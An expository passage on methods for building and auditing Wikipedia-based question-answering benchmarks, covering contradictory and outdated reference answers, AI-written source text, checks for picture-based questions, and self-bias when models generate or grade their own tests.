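Wikipedia's editors mark some contradictions with a warning tag. In *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) used these tags to build a benchmark of 253 items, each with a question, two conflicting passages, and an answer from each passage. In one item, three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse according to one passage, and two according to the other. In 36% of the items, the conflict appears only after some reasoning, such as subtracting the dead from the number of people aboard the *Lusitania* to get the number of survivors.

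The annotators spent about 30 minutes on each tag, partly because they had to check whether it was still valid. They could verify only 130 of the 261 tags. An editor may fix an article and leave the tag in place, or may have been mistaken when adding it. Semnani and colleagues also found that editors had since resolved many of the tagged contradictions, so even a verified label that was right in February 2024 may not describe the current article.

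Tags are also so rare that skipping tagged articles when generating questions will avoid hardly any of the contradictions. Hou and colleagues found about 1,200 tagged articles, whereas Semnani and colleagues' estimate implies at least 37.6 million contradicted facts.

Giving the generator both passages may not help much unless the prompt warns that they might disagree. Hou and colleagues gave five models two contradictory passages and a question. The best model, Llama 3 70B, properly reported both answers in 10.4% of cases without such a warning and 43.8% with it. GPT-4 did so in only 10.4% of cases even with the warning. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably do better, but a warning is easy to add.

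### Answers that used to be right

Some contradictions arise because an editor updates one article and forgets another. An item made from the neglected article is out of date from the start. Other items become outdated later. In March 2025, for example, astronomers recognized new moons of Saturn, raising its total from 146 to 274.

One remedy is to choose facts that seem unlikely to change. The raters for FACTS Search, for example, rejected answers that might change within five years. This requires predicting which answers will change, and it excludes much of what people want to know about current events.

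A second, more usual remedy is to put a date in the question, but it has to be the date of the fact rather than of the article. Suppose an article from November 2024 gives a town's population from the 2011 census. The question should then say "according to the 2011 census", because "as of November 2024" would make the answer wrong. A generator given only the date of the dump can easily make this mistake.

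A third is to store a link to the exact version of the page that the generator read. If the live article no longer matches the reference answer, a checker can then distinguish three possibilities:

- The generator misread the old version, and the item was always faulty.
- The old version was wrong and an editor has corrected it, so the item was also faulty from the start, and past scores are affected.
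- The world has changed, and the item needs only a date.

The link doesn't make the answer any truer. A frozen copy of the Châtellerault table will support 1492 forever.

Dates and links don't reveal when an item needs attention, so a benchmark also needs scheduled rechecks. If it kept losing questions as fast as FRAMES, which lost 5.5% in three months, the share outdated after a year would be

$$1-(1-0.055)^4 \approx 20\%$$

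The real loss would probably slow down, since the facts most likely to change go out of date first. To reduce the work of rechecking, a program can compare the stored version of each page with the live one and send people only the items whose supporting sentence has changed. This would miss outdated answers where nobody has updated the article, so people should still check a random sample of the rest. If they change any reference answers, the project should publish a new version, because scores on the two versions wouldn't be comparable.

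### Passages that a language model wrote

The most recent figures on AI-written text in Wikipedia come from the Korean edition. In *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied WikiVault, an editing tool that uses a language model mainly to translate English articles. Only 55 editors used it in its first ten months, but they used it to produce 11.1% of new articles and 27.0% of added content. Wikipedia's software tags every such edit, so these figures are counts rather than an AI detector's estimates. They omit text that people paste from a chatbot and include passages that editors may have revised heavily.

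Translation also makes agreement between language editions weaker evidence that an answer is correct. If a Korean article is a translation of the English one, it will contain the same mistakes, so an annotator who compares the two hasn't checked the answer against an independent source.

There seems to be no comparable count for English Wikipedia. Its editors banned AI-generated content from new and existing articles in March 2026, as Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports, though they may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing. The available estimates measure different things:

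- Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, put the influence of language models at about 1% in certain categories of article.
- Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that a detector flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles (5.8%) created since 2022 through the organisation's programmes, which bring students and academics to Wikipedia.
- Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) puts the flagged share of its students' contributions at just above 10%, down from a peak in spring 2025. Most of the flagged text was in drafts and exercises, not live articles.

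The share is probably lower in the whole encyclopedia than in new contributions, because much of the text is older than ChatGPT. But a benchmark about recent events draws on the newest text.

AI-written text is a problem for evidence passages mainly because its citations often don't support it. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) summarises a September 2026 panel whose speakers said that current models can get facts right and suggest relevant sources but usually fail to match a claim to its source. One speaker, an art historian, had found at least one unverifiable claim in every piece of flagged student work. 林's *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (2026) describes an AI-written passage in the article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The German and French sources it cited were real but off topic, and the French one was about a different creature.

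A generator could turn that passage into a clear question whose answer the passage supports well, and an annotator who saw a footnote to a real publication would have little reason to doubt the answer. Only someone who opened the source would find the problem, which makes IRB's automatic check of cited sources valuable.

Even the cited source may be machine-written. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports more than 30,000 Wikipedia references to French-language news sites that the news outlet Next had identified as largely AI-generated. Annotators who search the wider web face the same problem. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of web pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6% among the most widely linked sites, which include Wikimedia's. This gives annotators some reason to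 prefer well-established sources, although the figures don't measure accuracy.

A project could avoid nearly all chatbot text by using a dump from before late 2022, but many of the answers would be out of date. A better compromise is to use the current article and keep only sentences that were already there in 2022, since editors have had years to correct them. This works poorly for new subjects, and it doesn't exclude articles that simple programs generate from databases. According to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), more than half of the articles in the Vietnamese and Serbo-Croatian editions are automatically generated. A multilingual benchmark such as MultiWikiQA may therefore test models on a lot of text that no person wrote.

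### When agreement with Wikipedia is enough

Some benchmarks test reading rather than truth, so their right answer is whatever the passage supports. A false passage can be useful in such a test, because a model that gives the passage's answer must have read it instead of relying on memory. When Hou and colleagues supplied only one of two conflicting passages, the five models gave that passage's answer 83–98% of the time. The Châtellerault table would be good material for a reading test.

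The argument is also partly convincing for tests of memory. If the aim is to measure how much a model retained from Wikipedia, a model that repeats a mistaken figure from an article has retained that figure. Checking against Wikipedia also takes much less work than establishing the truth, and it gives annotators a definite standard where outside sources disagree.

But a model trained on Wikipedia has probably seen both the duke's biography and the table. Wikipedia supports both 1515 and 1492, so even on this standard, the project has to look for contradictions elsewhere in the encyclopedia. Models also learn from books, journals and other websites, and one that learned the correct date there would be marked wrong if the answer key had the other date.

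Most of the benchmarks discussed here, including SimpleQA and FACTS, present their scores as measures of factual accuracy, and readers will interpret them that way. Their reference answers therefore have to be true, and support from a Wikipedia page is only evidence that they are. A project that can check only whether Wikipedia supports an answer can write questions about Wikipedia's content, for instance by asking which year is listed for the title in "Wikipedia's table of the dukes of Châtellerault". This makes the reference answer correct, although few people would want to know what the table lists.

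## Whether the question fits the picture

A picture gives an item one more way to go wrong. *WikiVQABench* (Shbita, Li and Gentile, 2026), a benchmark from IBM Research, includes the question "Which city hosts the temple in the image?" The reference answer is Byblos, in Lebanon, and the picture should show the Temple of the Obelisks. A good item of this kind meets four conditions:

- The picture shows the right subject. With a photograph of another temple, the answer could be wrong.
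- The question needs the picture. "Which city hosts the Temple of the Obelisks?" names the temple, so nobody has to look.
- Nobody can read the answer off the picture. A road sign saying "Byblos" would turn a test of knowledge into a test of reading.
- Nobody can guess the answer without the picture. If the other options were rivers, anyone could pick out the city.

The reference answer can be wrong only if the item fails the first condition. Failing any of the other three changes what the item measures but leaves the answer correct.

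### A generator that never sees the picture

Shbita and colleagues took their pictures and captions from WIT, a collection of 37 million image-text pairs from Wikipedia. A program traced each picture to its article and fetched the Wikidata facts about the article's subject. It dropped rare kinds of fact and anything about protected attributes such as religion or nationality, then turned the rest into short phrases, such as "1300 kilometres" for the length of the Karakoram Highway.

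The temple's caption was "Temple of the Obelisks", and the facts were that it is a temple, a ruin and an archaeological site, and is in Byblos. Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct, a text model with 8 billion parameters, used the caption and facts to write the question, the answer and three wrong options. The wrong options were Tripoli, Beirut and Sidon, which are sensible because they are also Lebanese cities.

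The model had to assume that the picture showed the article's subject, which is often untrue. For example, an article about an architect may include a photograph of a museum. The facts are about the architect, so the model may ask when "the person in the image" was born. A precise caption can prevent this, but many captions are vague.

The prompt probably added to the problem. It required questions to be "directly related to the image", but not to depend on both the picture and outside knowledge. Reviewers had to enforce that second requirement afterwards.

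### What an 85.5% rejection rate means

The reviewers saw each picture with its question and four options, and the form marked the reference answer in green. They judged whether the facts were right, whether the question matched the picture, and whether it needed knowledge beyond what the picture shows. They kept 344 of the 2,369 drafts (14.5%), some with revisions, and rejected the rest.

The 85.5% is a rejection rate, so it isn't comparable with the fault rates discussed earlier. The reviewers would have rejected "What animal is in the picture?" even if it were clear, correct and well matched to its picture, because it needs no outside knowledge. Shbita and colleagues don't break the rejections down by reason, so the share of drafts with errors could be far lower than 85.5%.

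The figure does show that reviewers must check nearly seven drafts for each item kept. Suppose one person checks each draft and 10% of human-written drafts fail, as in ListQA. By the earlier cost formula, human writing then takes less time overall unless a question takes more than about five times as long to write as to check. This may overstate the advantage of human writing, because a reviewer can reject a picture of the wrong thing in seconds.

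The quality of the 344 finished items is hard to judge because Shbita and colleagues give no agreement figure and don't say how many people reviewed each draft. Showing the answer in green encourages reviewers to accept it. The review form, as they describe it, has no caption or link to the article. Few people know the Temple of the Obelisks by sight, so a reviewer who doesn't look it up can confirm only that the picture shows a ruin.

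The stated criteria also don't include whether someone could answer without the picture. Someone who sees only the temple question might choose Byblos because it is famous for its ancient remains. Fifteen models scored between 24.7% and 75.6% (guessing would give 25%), but Shbita and colleagues report no scores with the pictures removed.

Some faults seem to have passed the human checks. One published question asks which "taxonomic group" a spider belongs to, with the options Mygale, Araneidae, Salticidae and Theraphosidae. The last three are families, but Mygale is an old genus name for tarantulas, which make up the family Theraphosidae. A picture of a tarantula would therefore have two defensible answers. The six questions that all fifteen models got wrong are a good place to look for more faults.

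### Questions that ask for index codes

Shbita and colleagues put 64 of the 344 items (18.6%) in a category called "knowledge identifier", which covers both index codes and biological groups such as genera. Some of the codes, such as D12.776.157.530.450.437, come from Medical Subject Headings, the vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index research. Codes make up 110 of the benchmark's 1,376 answer options, so if each code question offers four codes, there are about 28 such questions.

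A question about a spider's genus tests whether a model can look closely at the spider and connect what it sees to biology. A code question also starts with recognising the subject, but it requires knowing a string of digits that hardly any doctor would memorise. A model could recognise a protein and know a great deal about it, yet still fail. Another could answer correctly by elimination, because codes that begin with D12.776 stand for proteins. The score is therefore a poor measure of how well a model understands pictures.

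These questions probably got in by mistake. The program was supposed to remove facts with labels such as "code" or "identifier", because they have "little semantic value for visual reasoning". The questions would suit a test of search better, because a model could look up the code once it had recognised the subject. In a test without search, the simplest remedy is to report their scores separately.

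### InfoSeek starts from labelled pictures

InfoSeek largely avoids the problem of identifying what a picture shows. Chen and colleagues started from existing collections in which each picture already had a label, such as a bird species or a landmark, with a link to its Wikipedia article. They then used templates to write questions about "this bird" or "this building".

They inspected 500 template items and found at most 1.2% incorrect. Of 200 items from their human writers, 5% had a wrong answer. Templates may be more accurate, but the two checks may not have been equally strict.

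For the human-written questions, expert annotators also checked the finished combinations of picture, question and answer. They rejected bad pictures and clarified the question if several objects were in view, for example by specifying which building it was about. Checking 1,000 items took an hour and a half, or about five seconds each, because most pictures had a single object. An annotator can notice a second building in that time but can't confirm which church the first one is, so the benchmark relies on the original labels for that.

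*Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026), a more recent audit, raises doubts about the template answers. A language model judged that the subject's Wikipedia page did not support the answer in about 22% of InfoSeek items, compared with about 1% in the similar Encyclopedic VQA. Chen and colleagues had reported that 97% of a sample of 200 answers could be found in the articles. The two findings may differ because an answer can appear in an article that doesn't support it. For example, a building's page can mention Italy without saying that the architect was born there. The language model could also have misjudged some items, and an answer from Wikidata can be true even if the Wikipedia article omits it.

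According to the same audit, pictures with only one object are a problem because a system can find the right article by matching images, without working out which object the question is about. Such pictures are quick to check, but they make the test easier than real use.

### Three people for each picture in OVEN

Hu, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Open-domain Visual Entity Recognition*, describe a much slower check. Their benchmark, OVEN, asks models to match something in a picture to one of about six million Wikipedia articles. Thirty trained annotators worked on its most carefully checked part, with three people for each item. The form gave them three tasks:

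1. Decide whether the linked article has the right meaning. "Tornado" can be a storm or a military aircraft.
2. Decide whether the answer is physically present in the picture.
3. Rewrite the question so that no other object in the picture fits, and so that nobody can answer it without looking.

The annotators found that 8.4% of the links were wrong and that 10.3% of the answers were not visible. These figures count only items that "more than 2 annotators" reported, which taken literally means all three, so a majority vote could have given higher rates. Hu and colleagues meant the visibility question mainly for pictures of words, such as a wall painted with "love" and linked to the article on love. One of their sources was a set of questions about text in pictures, so 10.3% is a poor estimate of the rate for ordinary encyclopedia photographs.

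The annotators rewrote 99.9% of the questions. The originals can't nearly all have been faulty, so the annotators probably treated rewriting as compulsory. Rewriting still made the questions more specific. Many of the originals came from templates such as "what is the species of the plant in this image?"

Annotation took an average of 4.6 minutes per question at $17.80 an hour. If 4.6 minutes is the time for one annotator, three annotators cost about $4 per question.

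Hu and colleagues also tested how well people can identify the subjects. Three annotators with search engines answered 100 questions between them and scored 77.7%. An annotator's failure to recognise the subject therefore doesn't show that the picture is wrong. To check identity reliably, annotators need the caption, the source page and other pictures of the same thing.

### Taking the picture away

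The easiest way to test whether a question needs its picture is to ask it without the picture. Chen and colleagues gave the language model PaLM only the questions, and it scored 5.6% on InfoSeek. On ViQuAE, an earlier benchmark of knowledge questions about pictures, it scored 31.5%, about nine points higher than the best system that used the pictures. Some ViQuAE questions can be answered without the picture, such as "Who betrayed him for 30 pieces of silver?"

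Many popular benchmarks still fail this test. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models scored 66.7% without pictures on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of expert-level exam questions. Sometimes the wording or the options gave the answer away, and some questions needed only general knowledge. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes the same weakness in leading models. In every pairing of model and benchmark, the accuracy without pictures was greater than the accuracy that pictures added. A model that scored 50% without pictures and 80% with them would fit this pattern.

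Questions based on Wikipedia can do much better. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 30,000 items. Across 21 models, the average score was about 5% without the pictures, while the best model scored 57.1% with them. Some of the questions describe how a person in the picture looks and then ask for a fact about that person, so the text alone helps little. But a low score without pictures doesn't show that the items are sound, because a wrong reference answer is also hard to guess. Ma and colleagues used a model to check that the picture, question and answer agreed.

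Multiple-choice questions make the test harder to interpret. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that at least one of five models answered 2,190 of 4,751 picture questions (46%) correctly without the picture. However, 59% of those questions were multiple choice or yes-or-no, and five models have five chances to be lucky. If $k$ models guess independently among $m$ options, the chance that at least one is right is

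$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^k$$

If five models each guess independently among four options without seeing the picture, there is a 76% chance that at least one guesses right. A project that deleted every item any of them got right could therefore lose about three quarters of its good items to luck. Removing the options as well as the picture is safer because it makes a lucky guess unlikely.

The options can also give the answer away when the picture is present. For a Polish benchmark, *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) describes a second control that keeps the picture and the options but removes the question. If a model still picks the right option, that option may be the only one that fits the picture.

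### Filters that also check recognition

Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, combine the no-picture test with two others. They had a language model write questions from Wikipedia about foods, landmarks and everyday things, such as "In which city is the Gateway of India located?" A second version of each question referred to the picture instead of naming the subject. For each model they tested, they kept an item only if it passed three filters:

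- The model could name the subject of the picture.
- The model answered correctly when it had both the picture and the subject's name.
- The model did not answer correctly when the picture was meaningless. They tried black, white and random noise, and in some cases an empty input, and took the most common reply.

The second filter also removes wrong reference answers unless the model makes the same mistake, whereas a hardness filter keeps them. But each model ends up with its own set of items, so the scores can't fairly rank models. Ashok and colleagues instead wanted to measure whether models can use what they know when they have only a picture to go on. Accuracy averaged 84.7% when the text named the subject and 42.1% when only the picture identified it.

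None of the filters reliably catches a second correct answer. One item asks who led an expedition to the Grand Canyon, and the reference answer is John Wesley Powell, but other people led expeditions there too. Three of the researchers checked 99 items and judged about 91% of the answers correct, but they were instructed to accept an answer even if others were equally right.

Their agreement was also weaker than the headline figure suggests. Fleiss' kappa, another statistic that corrects for chance, was 0.17 for answers about everyday things, 0.38 for food and 0.65 for landmarks. The overall figure of 0.66 looks like a copying error, because the reported share of the 99 answers on which all three people agreed, 90.9%, is the share for landmarks alone. The average of the three equal groups is 83%.

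### Automatic picture checks with a human sample

*MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates question production and has people check samples. Its program collects recent pictures from the web instead of Wikipedia, and most of its questions are about what the picture shows. Models write a question, an answer and a plan for working out the answer. Other tools then detect objects, colours and text in the picture. A language model that can't see the picture derives an answer from the tools' output, and the program keeps the item only if the two answers match. An update of about 5,900 items takes one to two hours and costs about $30.

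For each type of task, people checked the items for a random 10% of the pictures, and repeated this with two more independent samples. On average, 96.06% of the answers were correct. The three samples together cover about 1,600 different items, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong answers is roughly 3% to 5%. The $30 doesn't include this checking, which would cost about $590 for all three rounds at one minute per item and $20 an hour.

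The check covered only the final answers, so it doesn't show how many questions are ambiguous or answerable without the picture. One published item asks what medium an artwork is in, and the answer is oil painting. The plan cites as evidence the web page's title, which the tested models may never see. It concludes that the work is "oil or acrylic", so the item is sound only because acrylic is not among the options.

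Liu and colleagues also analyse an item whose wrong answer was not caught. Its photograph shows toy cars in a tilted grid. The tools found the cars and their colours correctly, but the final model placed a yellow car and an orange car on the same diagonal when they were in the same row. A person looking at the picture could have seen the mistake, but the final model had only coordinates.

### An order for checking

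These projects suggest five checks for questions that combine a picture with outside knowledge. The table applies them to questions about the Temple of the Obelisks, using faults made up as examples.

| Check | What the annotator does | A fault it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Compares the picture with the caption, the article and other pictures of the subject | The picture shows a temple in Baalbek. |
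| 2. Visibility | Looks for the subject, and for any text that gives the answer away | A tour group hides the temple, or a sign says "Byblos". |
| 3. Need for the picture | Tries to answer with the picture hidden | The question names the temple. |
| 4. Answer | Looks up the fact and tests every other option | Another option is Jbeil, the Arabic name for Byblos. |
| 5. Wording | Reads the question as a newcomer would | Two temples are in view, and "the temple" could be either. |

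The identity and visibility checks come first because failing either makes the rest of the work pointless. A vision model could remove obvious mismatches beforehand, which would have saved the WikiVQABench reviewers much effort. It shouldn't make the final decision, though, because it may also reject good pictures of subjects it fails to recognise, and those are useful test items.

Someone who has just confirmed the temple's identity can't fairly judge whether the question needs the picture, so a model or a second annotator who has seen only the text should do the third check. The fourth check is usually the slowest, so it should be done only after the item has passed the first three. The form should hide the reference answer until the annotator has recorded their own.

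The wording check comes last because the earlier checks often lead to changes, and it is best done by someone who has not read the article. Making a question clearer can also remove the need for the picture. For example, "Which city hosts the Bronze Age temple full of small obelisks?" rules out any other temple in view, but it also identifies the right one without the picture. Any reworded question should therefore go through the third check again.

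A project can then give a sample of finished items to people who have seen neither the article nor the answer. *GSM8K-V* (Yuan, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did something similar after turning school mathematics problems into generated pictures. Two people compared each set of pictures with the original problem to make sure the quantities matched and nothing necessary was missing. Annotators then answered from the pictures alone and got 91% right. For Wikipedia items, the testers would need a search engine, and the project would first recheck the questions they got wrong.

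## Whether faulty questions change which model looks best

Faulty questions can change how models rank if they lower some models' scores more than others'. A model that wrote the questions is most likely to benefit.

### How wrong answers move a score

Let $a$ be a model's accuracy on sound items, $e$ the share of items with a wrong reference answer, and $g$ the share of those wrong answers that the model repeats. The measured score is

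$$(1-e)\,a + e\,g$$

Suppose 5% of the reference answers are wrong, and two models answer 92% and 95% of the other questions correctly. If neither model repeats any of the wrong answers, they score 87.4% and 90.3%. Both scores fall and the gap shrinks slightly, but the stronger model still scores higher. Now suppose the weaker model wrote the test and repeats 70% of its own wrong answers. Its score rises to 90.9%, above the stronger model's 90.3%.

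In general, the weaker model overtakes the stronger one if its $g$ is higher by more than $(1-e)/e$ times the true gap.

| Wrong reference answers | Difference in $g$ that cancels a 1-point lead | Difference in $g$ that cancels a 3-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 points | Impossible |
| 5% | 19 points | 57 points |
| 10% | 9 points | 27 points |
| 20% | 4 points | 12 points |

If 5% of the questions are faulty, a 3-point lead is reliable unless one model shares far more of the generator's mistakes than the other. Filtering for hard questions can easily raise the faulty share to 20%. At that level, even two models that had no part in writing the test could differ enough in the mistakes they share with the generator to reverse their ranking.

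Models get credit for matching wrong labels, even when they had no part in writing them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) describes corrections to the labels in image-recognition tests. On one set of images, the corrections turned 26% of the best model's errors into successes. They also turned 13% of its successes into errors, because it had been marked right for naming things that were not in the picture. These changes nearly cancelled out, so its score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%.

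### How much models gain on their own tests

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured self-bias, the advantage a model has on a benchmark it wrote. To adjust for differences in difficulty between benchmarks, they divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same benchmark. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own benchmark minus the ratio on a human-made one. For example, a model that scores 66% on its own benchmark, where the group averages 60%, has a ratio of 1.10. If it matches the group's average on the human-made benchmark, its ratio there is 1.00, so its self-bias is 0.10.

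Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote benchmarks in mathematics and language understanding. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the group averages 60%, those figures correspond to about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

Some individual results are hard to interpret because several models had probably seen the human-made questions in training. This exposure inflates their scores on the human-made test and makes their self-bias look too small. The averages are more reliable because one model's inflated ratio lowers the others' ratios.

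Yuan and colleagues then tested three possible causes separately:

- **Wrong answers.** They kept the human-written questions but used the model's own answers as the reference answers.
- **Choice of subject.** They kept the model's questions but had another model, o3-mini, reword and answer them in place of human annotators.
- **Wording.** They had the model reword the human-written questions and kept the human answers.

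| Cause | Bias in mathematics | Share | Bias in language understanding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 0.092 | 67% | 0.055 | 80% |
| Choice of subject | 0.025 | 18% | 0.008 | 11% |
| Wording | 0.021 | 15% | 0.006 | 9% |

The shares are approximate. In mathematics, the three add up to 0.137, a third more than the total self-bias, so the causes must overlap. But wrong answers are clearly the largest cause in both subjects.

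Yuan and colleagues also prove that self-marking raises scores on average. Take $T$ models, and let $p_i(y)$ be the chance that model $i$ gives answer $y$ to a question. Let $E_1$ be the average chance that a model's reply matches a reference answer it wrote itself, and $E_2$ the average chance that it matches one from a model picked at random from the group. Then

$$E_1 - E_2 = \frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i,j,y}\big(p_i(y)-p_j(y)\big)^2$$

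Squares are never negative, so $E_1$ is at least as large as $E_2$, and the two are equal only if all the models answer alike. Suppose one model names Sydney as Australia's capital 80% of the time and Canberra otherwise, while another names Canberra 90% of the time and Sydney otherwise. Their average score is 75% when each model marks its own answers, but 50.5% when the marker is chosen at random from the two. The proof covers only the group's average, so a less consistent model can still agree more often with a more consistent one than with itself.

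### What mixing generators achieves

*SILENCER* is also the name of a method for removing self-bias. Several models propose topics, and each generator draws on the combined list. A randomly chosen model from the group rewords each question. The generator then reconsiders its reference answer in light of the other models' answers. Finally, a program pools the generators' benchmarks, taking more questions from those whose scores agree best with the pooled result.

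Yuan and colleagues tried this on three subjects with two ways of generating questions. Average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The method used about 30% more tokens, the units of text that companies use to set charges for their models.

Most of the reduction in self-bias came from pooling the models' questions. With the main generation method, self-bias in mathematics started at 0.121. Shared topics, rewording and cross-checked answers together reduced it to 0.100, pooling in equal parts reduced it to 0.022, and the weights reduced it to 0.014. Dilution can explain most of the drop from pooling. If five models each write a fifth of the questions, a model's advantage on its own questions counts for only a fifth as much in its total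 score.

However, cross-checking only slightly improved the accuracy of the reference answers. With o3-mini as the judge, the share rated correct rose from 87.7% to 89.2%, which left about 11% wrong. A pooled benchmark can therefore be fair to the models that generated its questions and still contain many faulty items.

### Three models that each ranked themselves first

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and ETH Zurich, found self-bias strong enough to change which model ranked first. The study dealt mainly with translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written a text graded its translations from 1 to 6. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best.

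| Translator | Gemini as author and grader | GPT-4.1 as author and grader | Claude as author and grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.22** | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | **1.22** | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | **1.12** |

Each model came first on its own benchmark. Claude is the clearest case because it came last on the other two. Xu and colleagues define self-bias here as a model's rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two, so a negative number means a bias in the model's own favour. The values are −0.26 for Gemini, −0.29 for GPT-4.1 and −0.55 for Claude. The ranks do not average 2, as they would without ties, so the graders must often have given equal marks, and small preferences could decide the order.

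Much of the bias came from grading. When a separate translation-scoring program replaced the graders, the figures shrank to −0.12, −0.24 and −0.09. The rest came from the texts themselves. A model tends to repeat itself in a characteristic way in languages it writes poorly, and it handles those repetitions better than other models do. More than a fifth of Gemini's texts repeated the same words over and over. Xu and colleagues found less self-bias with the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts than with the 50 most repetitive.

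The effect was much weaker when the models wrote in English. Translating from English into Bemba or Aymara produced no consistent self-preference. Gemini and Claude also showed none on open-ended chatbot questions in English. GPT-4.1 gave itself an advantage of about 0.2 ranks on those questions, but it also gave the other two models an advantage.

These results matter most for multilingual projects such as MultiWikiQA, whose generator wrote questions in many languages that have little online text. They apply less to English factual questions, where the grader compares a short reply with a fixed answer, so style has little effect on the grade.

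### When the generator has a passage

Neither study tested questions written from Wikipedia passages. Giving the model a passage should reduce wrong answers, the largest cause of self-bias in Yuan and colleagues' results. It doesn't control wording, and it only partly controls the subject, because the model still chooses which fact to ask about even if a program chooses the page. In language understanding, subject and wording together accounted for about 0.014 of self-bias, or less than one point if the reference models average 60%. Passages don't prevent every wrong answer, but if they did, that would be a reasonable guess at the self-bias left.

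Majurski and Matuszek gave models passages, many from Wikipedia, to write questions from, and found that the models rarely scored highest on their own questions. But they compared raw scores, which also depend on how hard each model's questions are. GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so easy that nearly every model scored close to 100%, so a model could have an advantage on its own questions and still score higher on GPT-4.1 mini's.

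Two more recent studies adjusted for this. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) had three models write 560 questions each and found no significant advantage for models from the same family as the generator. The tested models ranked in nearly the same order whichever generator wrote the questions, though Google's Gemma 4 rose from third to second on those written by Google's Gemini. *DevBench* (2026) reports a similar lack of favouritism in programming tasks written by three generators.

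Averages can hide large differences, though. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of models that use software tools, models did only 0.5 points better on average on tasks written by models from their own family. But GLM-5.1 succeeded on 71.9% of its family's tasks and 46.4% of the others. Without its family's tasks, it would have tied with the third-placed model rather than clearly beating it. Two other models did more than 18 points worse on their own family's tasks. Self-bias can't explain that, so the task sets probably differed in difficulty or the samples were small.

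The risk is greater when answers score higher for resembling a model's own prose. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (2026) scores open-ended answers in Khmer by comparing them with a collection of model-written answers. Including a model's own answers in that collection raised its score by up to 0.04 and changed eight ranks among 19 models. Replacing the answers from the model's whole family lowered its score by 0.03 to 0.05, while replacing another family's answers changed it by less than 0.01.

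A project can limit the distortion by scoring each model only on items that other model families wrote. This is impossible when one model writes everything, as Gemini did with the draft answers for FACTS Parametric, but the distortion may then affect only that model. In *RankJudge* (2026), a test of how well models judge conversations, replacing GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the generator barely changed the rank of any judge except the two generators. Readers can therefore trust the other models' ranks more than the generator's.

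### Whether generated and human-written questions agree

Even without self-bias, a generated test could rank models differently from a human-written one because its questions are easier, longer or about other things. The broadest direct test, by Majurski and Matuszek, used 100 passages from each of twelve existing datasets. The agreement between the two rankings depended heavily on which model wrote the questions, in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The multiple-choice rank correlation was 0.92 with Llama 4 Maverick but only 0.25 with the small Llama 3.2 3B.

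The correlation for open-ended questions was weak overall, at 0.61, but this may depend on the datasets. In another comparison, a mix of generators reached 0.92 on open-ended questions, using a smaller group of datasets including the Wikipedia-based SQuAD, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. That is encouraging for Wikipedia benchmarks, but the large difference suggests that a new project should not assume either figure.

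Majurski and Matuszek also used textbooks to imitate six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They checked 120 of the generated questions and found 9 faulty (7.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.0% to 13.6%), but the rank correlation with the original was still 0.83. This fits the arithmetic above, since a moderate share of faults need not change the order of models that differ widely in ability. The models in YourBench's perfect match with the MMLU ranking also differed widely in ability.

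van Elburg and colleagues got a more mixed result with systems that search documents before answering. On each of their four datasets, they compared 100 questions written by GPT-4o with about 100 human-written ones. When the systems differed only in how much text they retrieved, the two sets of questions mostly agreed on which was best. When the systems used different language models, the agreement was often poor and sometimes negative.

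They suggest that GPT-4o's questions were simpler and more specific than the human ones, and that its style may have favoured GPT-4o. Several of their measures give higher scores to answers that share the reference answer's wording, so a model can lose points for its style. However, the rankings also differed on measures that don't use a reference answer. The experiment compared only five language models, which make ten pairs, so a few close pairs could easily have changed the result.

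Agreement can also depend on the size of the test. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025), which introduced the main generation method that Yuan and colleagues later tested, reports a correlation of 0.953 with human-made benchmarks. In the later tests, the method's correlation was only 0.65 to 0.79, depending on the subject. Those tests used a different range of generators and 50 questions per topic instead of 500, and smaller sets make scores less precise.

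### When a ranking can tolerate errors

Studies that corrected existing benchmarks often found that scores changed more than rankings. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, accepting corrected labels alongside the originals raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. But on a sample of difficult images, the rankings before and after correction agreed on the order of about 95% of model pairs. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports that rankings also stayed stable when a program changed labels at random in 1,000 simulations. The formula predicts this, because random errors don't favour any particular model.

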